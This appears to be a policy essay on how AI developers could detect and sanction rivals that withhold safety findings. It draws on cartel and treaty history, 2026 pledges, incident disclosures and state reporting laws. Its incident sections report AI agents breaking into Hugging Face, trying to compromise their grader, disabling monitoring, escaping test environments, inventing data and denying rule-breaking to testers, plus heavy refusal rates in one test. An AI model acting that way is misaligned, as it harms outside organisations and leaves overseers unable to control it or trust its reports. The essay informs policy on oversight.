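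### The Sugar Institute

No regulator backed the American sugar refiners' arrangement, and courts eventually ruled against it. Refined cane sugar is much the same whoever sells it, and in the 1920s refiners often won customers with secret discounts. At the end of 1927, about fifteen companies that refined nearly all of the country's cane sugar founded the Sugar Institute. Its Code of Ethics made price cuts easier to detect by requiring each refiner to announce its prices and terms openly and offer them to every buyer. The Institute never set prices, production quotas or market shares, as Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*.

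Genesove and Mullin's 2001 article, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, draws on detailed notes of the members' weekly meetings. Members cheated, unlike the companies in Green and Porter's model. A refiner that suspected a rival could raise the matter at a meeting, where members discussed whether the rival had broken a rule or interpreted it differently. Members also announced unusual sales at meetings in advance, so that nobody mistook them for secret discounts. When members retaliated, they did so on a limited scale, and the arrangement survived. Genesove and Mullin attribute some of this restraint to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

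The trial court found that the sugar refiners' margins and profits rose substantially even though the industry had far more capacity than it needed. In 1936, the Supreme Court upheld an order against many of the Sugar Institute's practices.

AI developers could copy the practice of holding a hearing before punishing a member. A company accused of withholding a jailbreak could explain when it found the flaw and why it waited, and rivals could limit their response to the kind of data it had withheld. This would avoid some of the mistaken sanctions and repeated suspensions that occur when companies have only statistical evidence of a violation.

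However, the refiners had better evidence than AI developers would. A buyer with a secret discount from one refiner had a reason to mention it to another and ask for the same price. Nobody has a similar reason to reveal a jailbreak that a developer has hidden. The nearest equivalent might be evidence from testing a developer's old models. If a newly reported jailbreak works on an older model but not on a newer one, rivals can ask whether the developer found the flaw between the two releases and didn't report it. General improvements in training could also explain the difference, so the test would seldom justify a penalty.

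The Sugar Institute was also a cartel, and its stability harmed the people who bought sugar. Its record shows that competitors can detect and punish cheating when cooperation makes them money. Sharing safety findings may cost them money, and the main beneficiaries are often people outside the group. The Institute's methods, such as private weekly meetings and coordinated responses to a disloyal member, would work just as well for an agreement to release safety features late. Any forum that adopted them would need an outsider at the meetings and narrow limits on what members could discuss, both to protect the public and to comply with competition law.

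### Managing breaches or punishing them

Scholars of international law have argued over whether the sugar refiners' mild approach is enough when states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties and seldom break them out of calculated self-interest. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a government's lack of money or expertise, or the time that change takes. They recommended clarifying the rules, making each party's conduct visible, discussing problems and helping those who fall behind. In their view, sanctions burden the governments that impose them, governments rarely use them, and powerful states apply them unevenly. Political scientists call this the management school.

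George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but thought many treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Their view, known as the enforcement school, is that deeper cooperation usually brings larger gains from cheating and so needs a stronger threat of punishment.

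In the sharing game, an expected sanction of 0.5 was enough to deter a developer that trusted its rival to share. Suppose the two developers now agree to exchange their most valuable findings as well. Each gets 4 instead of 3 if both share, but one that withholds alone gets 5.5 instead of 3.5. The agreement is now more valuable to both, but the expected sanction must be three times as large, at 1.5. Members of a forum may comply fully with an agreement to exchange jailbreaks that are already public, but their cooperation is shallow.

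The two schools also expect different kinds of defectors. Chayes and Chayes's typical violator resembles a small developer that lacks the staff to write up its findings or misunderstood a deadline. Fining either would achieve little. The violator Downs and his colleagues describe is more like a developer that understands the rule and gains by breaking it, so advice would not stop it.

### The Montreal Protocol

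The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses both penalties and help. It bans trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Developing countries received ten extra years to meet the early targets, and since 1990 richer countries have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' additional costs. A committee of ten countries reviews cases of non-compliance. It can recommend help or a warning, and the parties can suspend a country's privileges under the treaty.

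The trade ban gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out lost access to a growing share of the market. It also let members stop making the chemicals with less fear that factories in non-member countries would take their customers. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the ban made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined, which turned participation into an assurance problem. The parties rarely had to use the ban, because every country eventually joined.

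Money also mattered, since China and India stayed out until the others had agreed to create the fund. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline to stop production, mainly because its economy had collapsed. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Incapacity caused the breach, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the remedy included export restrictions as well as aid.

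The parties have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the listed chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040. That is deep cooperation, but some of it was in countries' own interest anyway. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain about 1.4 trillion dollars from making the original cuts even if it acted alone, at a cost of 21 billion. It therefore had little reason not to make them, and industry soon developed substitutes that made the cuts easier for other countries. The treaty's success doesn't prove that the same combination would work on a developer that expects to lose a lead by sharing.

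Countries could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of one banned chemical, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than it would have if nobody were making it. The slowdown had begun around 2012, two years after the final deadline for ending production. Other scientists traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China, and these fell after the Chinese authorities took action. Detection took about six years even with atmospheric evidence, and a jailbreak that a company hides leaves no such trace.

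### The four cases and AI developers

| Case | Parties | Visibility of cheating | Common fate | Outside backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Several dozen utilities | High: inspectors inside the plants | Strong, partly by law | A regulator that can close a plant | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | About 180 companies | Low: members graded themselves | Moderate: reputation only | Ordinary pollution law, unconnected to the codes | No reduction in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |
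| Sugar Institute | About 15 refiners | Fairly high: open prices and talkative buyers | Strong: one discount could spread | None, and a hostile court in the end | Higher profits at customers' expense |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly all countries | Fairly high, though slow | Strong: one ozone layer | Trade restrictions and a fund | Near elimination of the chemicals |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Low for hidden flaws | Moderate, and weaker when a rival's accident brings customers | No published penalty | No published measure |

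The three arrangements that held together all gave members a way to notice cheating and an effective response to it, while Responsible Care had neither in its first years. The number of members does not explain the difference, since the treaty with almost 200 parties did better than the chemical programme with 180. The sugar refiners needed no outside enforcer because they could match a rival's discount immediately and afford to do so. King and Lenox conclude more cautiously from the chemical and nuclear cases that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's conduct and do not compete with it.

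Four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because several of them varied together. INPO had better inspections than Responsible Care, a stronger regulator behind it and members that hardly competed. The certification studies come closest to testing one condition alone, and they suggest that outside checks achieve little without consequences. The Forum resembles the Sugar Institute in size and Responsible Care in most other respects.

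### Arrangements that left no record

All four arrangements lasted long enough for someone to study them. The Sugar Institute's meeting notes became available because the government sued it, and Rees chose INPO because it seemed to work. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public already regarded as untrustworthy or dangerous. Firms in those industries had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, so the record may make joint policing look easier than it is elsewhere. The record could also make it look harder, because such programmes can attract members with something to hide, as Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

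Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2006 review of cartel studies found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but that many broke up in less than one. New competitors and changing market conditions were among their greatest difficulties, and AI developers face plenty of both. These findings leave out cartels that fell apart before anyone discovered them. Outsiders might likewise never have learned of a confidential contract among several AI companies to exchange safety findings if it had ended after six months.

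## How AI developers have behaved with few sanctions

Frontier AI developers have made safety promises to governments and to one another since 2023 and have rarely faced a penalty for breaking them. Their conduct up to early December 2026 gives some idea of how much reputation and self-interest alone can make them cooperate.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

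Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The method works even less well for sharing, because outsiders can see that a company has joined a forum but not what it tells the other members. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it five days after making the commitments, so they could claim to have kept the promise about a forum before any of them had shared a jailbreak.

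At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. These documents set out which safeguards a developer will have in place before it builds or releases a dangerous model. Four more companies signed the pledge later. The research organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks during 2025, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one.

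Bad publicity was the main sanction for breaking these promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" release counts as a release. The episode did Google no obvious harm.

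In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no public information about any procedure at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published accounts of how criminals and foreign governments misused their models. Such accounts are easier to publish than accounts of a company's own mistakes, because they blame outsiders and show the company catching them. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to incidents, but such plans need not include telling anyone else what happened.

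### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no penalties either. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
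- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. At the 3 December meeting, the companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to know whether the companies would meet them.

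The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (October 2026) argues that the commitments add little to what leading developers had already promised. It describes the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards as having more potential, because this might ease their worries about competition law.

The Accord could deter carelessness inside a company if its directors take bad audits seriously. It does less to reassure rivals, because each company's own board judges its compliance and the reported terms don't require anyone to show an auditor's findings to the other signatories. The signatories include xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to it. A developer therefore has to compare several overlapping lists to learn what its rivals have promised.

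In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and disclose the risks of their models. Early warnings are close to what an arrangement for sharing safety data needs. However, Google and Meta had not signed, and the signatories had not explained how anyone would enforce the agreement.

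### Testing each other's models in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated with each other more than any general pledge required. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some of its safeguards to allow the testing. They published the results on the same day in late August.

Testers found problems with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and that OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Anthropic's models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

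The two companies cooperated despite being close rivals and facing no known penalty for pulling out. The exercise's design may explain why it worked. Both companies took the same risk at the same time, so neither had to go first. The tester found the flaws, so the developer could not hide them. The findings were also fairly safe to reveal, since they concerned models already on sale, and OpenAI had released a newer one, GPT-5, three weeks before publication. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of whether either company would volunteer a serious flaw in an unreleased model.

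### The binding agreement

A legally binding version would have added a sanction, because either company could have sued the other for a breach. Press reports on it from September 2026 differ on whether the talks were still going on.

| Source | Account of the talks |
|---|---|
| The Information | The companies "neared" a deal |
| SBS News | They negotiated earlier in 2026, and it is unclear whether they finished before the Hugging Face incident in July |
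| Rai and Mint | They are still negotiating |
| Ehsan | They abandoned the deal for unknown reasons |

All of these reports go back to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. SBS News summarizes it most carefully and attributes the uncertainty to a person who knew about the talks. Rai and Mint seem to have reported past negotiations as current. The claim that the deal fell through comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which took it from a podcast's summary of the coverage. No reliable source reports that the companies signed anything, so the agreement should not count as an example of binding cooperation. There is also no good evidence that either company broke off the talks.

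Ehsan, who has no inside knowledge, suggests why lawyers might have advised against the deal. A tester learns where its rival's model fails and could train its own model on the rival model's answers. A written warning from a rival also creates evidence that the developer knew about a danger. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, used the same point about warnings to support cross-testing when he proposed in September that rivals test one another's models before release. He said that liability "would be enormous" if a company ignored a rival's warning.

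Musk treats liability as a deterrent against releasing a dangerous model, and it probably would be one. But a developer can avoid that liability by refusing to let rivals test its models. Unless testing is mandatory, the threat of liability could therefore discourage the companies with the most to hide from taking part.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

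According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (September 2026, in Chinese), which summarizes The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The safety organization the three companies plan to form would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises.

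Clear rules would help even without a penalty, because they would define a breach. At present a developer can wait two months to report an accident and plausibly say it broke no promise. But the three founders had not decided who would belong, and did not expect Meta or most makers of open models, which anyone can download, to face evaluation at first. In Shinada and Yamagishi's second experiment, players who knew that others were immune from punishment did not contribute more. The founders would be in a similar position if their strongest unregulated rival could ignore the rules.

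Critics in the industry worry that the Frontier Model Forum could become a barrier to smaller competitors. One person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Developers have put conditional cooperation into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google's framework of February 2025 states that the company's adoption of the measures in the framework may depend on whether other companies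 adopt similar ones.

Anthropic included a comparable escape clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In February 2026 it went further and weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

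These clauses fit the assurance game. A developer that would accept costly safeguards only if its rivals did so has reason to want a sanction that binds all of them, which could persuade it to keep its stricter rules. The clauses also give an excuse to a company that wants to loosen its rules anyway, since some competitor will nearly always have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment makes that excuse harder to use quietly.

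A conditional cooperator should also raise its standards when its rivals raise theirs, but the clauses only cover lowering standards when rivals lower theirs. They also apply to safeguards, which competitors can observe, rather than to shared findings. OpenAI can see that a rival has released a model and can test its safeguards, but it can't see whether the rival has kept a jailbreak secret. A similar clause about sharing would therefore depend on suspicion.

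### Matching Anthropic's evaluators

Two pledges in September 2026 come closer to showing a rise in standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

OpenAI followed through about two months later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo may examine some unreleased models, and records of when OpenAI had to intervene, to judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers. METR will assess monitoring and behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers study models during training and will publish its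 findings.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (October 2026) notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

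Altman's pledge looks like conditional cooperation, since a rival moved first and OpenAI followed with action. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It signed with the four evaluators the same week California sued it, and it said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. It might have invited outside evaluators even without Anthropic's example. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to see what OpenAI did if Anthropic dismissed its evaluators.

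Musk's response to the same exchange was "Dario is right". A company gives up nothing by agreeing in this way, so it would be a mistake to count his response as a matching pledge.

### Cutting off a rival's access

In the clearest case of one AI developer sanctioning another, the offence was commercial. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to its Claude models in the summer of 2025, *Wired* reported that August. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

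Anthropic said OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking (comparing models' performance) and safety evaluations. The companies had mostly finished their joint tests by then, and they published the results a few weeks later as planned. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *TechCrunch* that the dispute and the joint tests were unrelated.

The episode shows that one developer can punish another without ending their cooperation on safety. It also suggests that a developer could stop selling a defector its coding tools while still sending it warnings, which would be milder than withholding safety data in return. The developer would lose some revenue, and competition law might limit how far several companies could do this together.

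Anthropic had two advantages that a developer punishing a rival for withholding safety data would lack. It had evidence of the breach, because a company that sells access to a model can see who uses it and often how. It also had a selfish reason to act, because OpenAI was about to launch a competing model. A developer gets no comparable benefit from punishing a rival that hid a jailbreak, and there is no public example of one doing so.

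### Incidents disclosed in 2026

In 2026 several developers admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, mostly during tests. The table gives the dates that are public, with "Unclear" where press accounts do not establish the date.

| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it disclosed | What had happened before disclosure |
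|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by its own account | 21 July | Hugging Face had reported the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI: models reached non-public data on Australian government websites | June | Unclear | After 21 July | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic: models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
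| Anthropic: a fourth case | Unclear | Unclear | About 9 September | Anthropic had disclosed the first three |
| Meta: a model went beyond its test environment | Unclear | Unclear | By 29 September | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs |
| OpenAI: agents used inside the company were able to disable monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | Early October | US authorities had opened inquiries |
| Google | No disclosed incident in Infosecurity Magazine's count | | | |

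*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) gives the date of OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI gave its own chronology in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's first three cases in July, and Reuters reported the fourth in September. California's complaint includes the Australian case, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (November 2026).

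Google's row is empty, perhaps because its models stayed within their test environments, because the company didn't look as hard, or because it found something and didn't disclose it. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, but he was defending his company against a lawsuit at the time.

### Late discovery and silence

Anthropic disclosed its earliest case between three and four months after it happened, and OpenAI took at least three weeks to disclose the Australian one. These delays would be damning if the companies had known about the accidents all along, but a developer can't report an accident it hasn't noticed. A penalty for silence would not make such a developer report sooner. The penalty might make it watch its agents more carefully, but only if it also covered accidents the developer should have noticed.

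Only the Hugging Face case has a public date for when the developer learned of the incident. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident one day after learning of it. California disputes part of this account, alleging that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, November 2026). A penalty for late disclosure that is counted from when a company learns of an incident would give it a reason to find out slowly. The dispute also shows how hard it can be to establish when a company knew.

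Disclosing within one day is fast, but OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and investigators would probably have traced it to them too. A developer in that position doesn't need the threat of a fine to disclose. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if its agents had damaged only its own machines.

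Incidents from April and June became public only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. ITPro describes what followed as a wave of admissions. The Hugging Face attack may have prompted other developers to search their records, or they may have already known about the incidents and found it easier to speak once a rival had taken the worst of the publicity. The public dates fit both explanations. If the second is right, these developers were reluctant cooperators, afraid of being the only company to admit a failure, and they had stayed silent for weeks or months while there was no penalty for silence.

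Outsiders learned of a much larger number in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had subpoenaed the company in October, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI gave the figure in response or how many of the cases it had already published. Many may have been trivial, since IBTimes UK stresses that these were not 80 confirmed attacks. Even so, the total became public through an authority that, unlike rivals or journalists, could compel answers.

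The figure is a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that searches thoroughly and counts every case will look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic had reported four cases, but it may have counted only those that affected outsiders, run fewer tests or looked less closely than other developers.

### Disclosures that nobody forced

The companies appear to have disclosed some problems that they could have kept secret. OpenAI published several examples of agents cheating on their tasks, including one that invented data after failing to retrieve it. No outsider seems to have been able to discover this. In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to disable the systems meant to monitor them, and about a month later it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings are unflattering for a company that sells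 such models. Press accounts also indicate that the news of Anthropic's breaches came from Anthropic itself.

Both companies also let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, examined the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. METR then began investigating Anthropic's incidents. An outside investigator can contradict the company's account, so allowing an investigation would be a considerable risk for a developer that only wanted to look open.

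The companies also had selfish reasons for this candour. After July, OpenAI had to convince customers, employees and regulators that it was no longer hiding anything, and small admissions may have helped. Both companies were calling for industry standards and could cite the incidents as evidence that standards were needed. Some disclosures may also have been legally required, and therefore less voluntary than they looked. Whatever their motives, developers disclosed damaging information about themselves without any rival or joint body threatening to punish them for withholding it.

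Bonta's complaint then cited OpenAI's own reports, including the one about disabled monitoring, as evidence that the company endangered the public and misled it about safety. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem that all major developers had found. No court has ruled on the claims, which concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it promised about safety, not its decision to report. Other developers may still notice that publishing less would have given the state fewer examples. Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many reports after prosecutors took three controllers to court. In early December it was too soon to tell whether AI developers had become more guarded.

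There is no comparison group to show how much a penalty for silence would have changed, because the leading American developers all worked with few sanctions over the same months and were reacting to the same attack. The record also leaves out any incidents that developers managed to keep secret. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents and outsiders notice five. The developer announces those five and three others. The public then sees eight incidents, all of which the company admitted, and might think it completely open, although it hid 12 of the 15 it could have hidden.

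Embedded evaluators could begin to measure how candid developers are about safety incidents. Apollo Research is due to see OpenAI's records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and it could compare them with what OpenAI has published. The share of recorded serious incidents that OpenAI had also published would be better evidence of candour than any count of disclosures. OpenAI would have to let Apollo publish the result, and Anthropic would have to allow the same comparison before anyone could say which company was more open.

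## Legal penalties for silence, and legal limits on punishing a rival

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents and allow fines if they don't. These duties apply whether or not the developer agrees, whereas an evaluator working inside OpenAI needs the company's permission to publish its findings.

### Four reporting laws

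The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of the three state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy much of its wording. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They require a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

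- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

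The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Their developers must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
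|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
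| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California start date, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois fines. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, a year after incident reporting begins. The state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, sets fixed limits for "undue delay",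 such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, whereas New York requires one once the developer reasonably believes an incident has taken place. A developer in California can therefore postpone its deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished, which is harder to do under New York's rule.

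### Who learns about a report

None of the four laws requires a developer to tell its rivals about an incident. A developer that finds a jailbreak for making a pathogen and fixes it before anyone uses it doesn't have to report it as an incident at all. The laws therefore penalise only a small part of the silence that a sharing arrangement is meant to prevent.

Rivals will also struggle to tell who has complied. The state agencies will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A reluctant cooperator could learn that developers had reported four incidents without learning whether its main competitor had reported any.

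Confidentiality is also weaker protection than the immunity that Denmark gave pilots and controllers who reported in time. California's officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers. In Illinois the attorney general receives every report directly and is the only official who can seek fines under the act. By contrast, NASA's reporting system gained pilots' trust by keeping reports away from the regulator that could punish them.

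There has been little enforcement so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No penalty is publicly known. The complaint concerned a broken promise about safeguards, not a missing report, so even a successful case would have shown little about how the state punishes silence. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is not about a missing report either.

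### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the law may not have required it to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the question in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident in the same way.

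Three of the four definitions require kinds of actual harm that the breach did not cause. The remaining definition, which covers deception, has several elements.

| Element | Arnold and Llerena's assessment |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Possible. The agents got around restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to finish the task |
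| It did so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour | Arguably met. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet. The financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and the link to a future disaster is remote |

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July, before outside investigators had published their findings, that the breach was arguably not reportable. The law firm Holland & Knight later described how the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Those facts strengthen the case that the agents tried to subvert OpenAI's controls. They do much less to establish the third element, and an incident must meet every element to be reportable.

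An unclear trigger weakens deterrence because a developer can discount the fine by its chance of winning in court. If its lawyers see a one-in-three chance that a judge would find the incident reportable, the expected fine is a third of what it would be under a clear rule. The developer also has a reason not to investigate, since it may need to know a good deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law covers it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the purpose of reporting is to produce that information.

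The trigger also gives developers little assurance that their rivals will report. One developer might read the definition broadly and report every escape from a test environment, while another reads it narrowly and reports none, which may be legal. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A conditional cooperator that noticed this might well start to read the definition narrowly too.

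Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to incidents that reveal unexpected or dangerous capabilities or security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a broad duty would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena would limit that burden by letting developers report many incidents periodically, and in some cases anonymously and in aggregate. They would also give agencies the power to demand details, because current laws require little more than a date and a short description. Anonymity would make it safer for developers to report candidly, but it would leave rivals just as unsure about one another.

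### Whether the fines are large enough

A rough calculation shows how the fines compare with what a developer might gain by staying silent. It depends on the following assumptions:

- Reporting an incident would delay the developer's next model by one month, and staying silent would avoid the delay.
- The new model would raise revenue by 10%, so a month's delay costs 10% of a month's revenue. The calculation ignores the cost of running the model.
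- The developer earns $40 billion a year. The Business Times reported in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, that OpenAI's revenue was running slightly above that rate.
- The developer earned the same amount in the previous financial year, on which the EU bases its fine.
- A developer that is caught pays the maximum fine and suffers no other loss.

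Under these assumptions, silence is worth about $333 million. The table shows the expected fine for several illustrative probabilities of being caught and fined, because no regulator has published an actual figure.

| Fine | 10% chance | 50% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in one state) | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $3 million (first violation in all three states) | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |
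| 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) | $120 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

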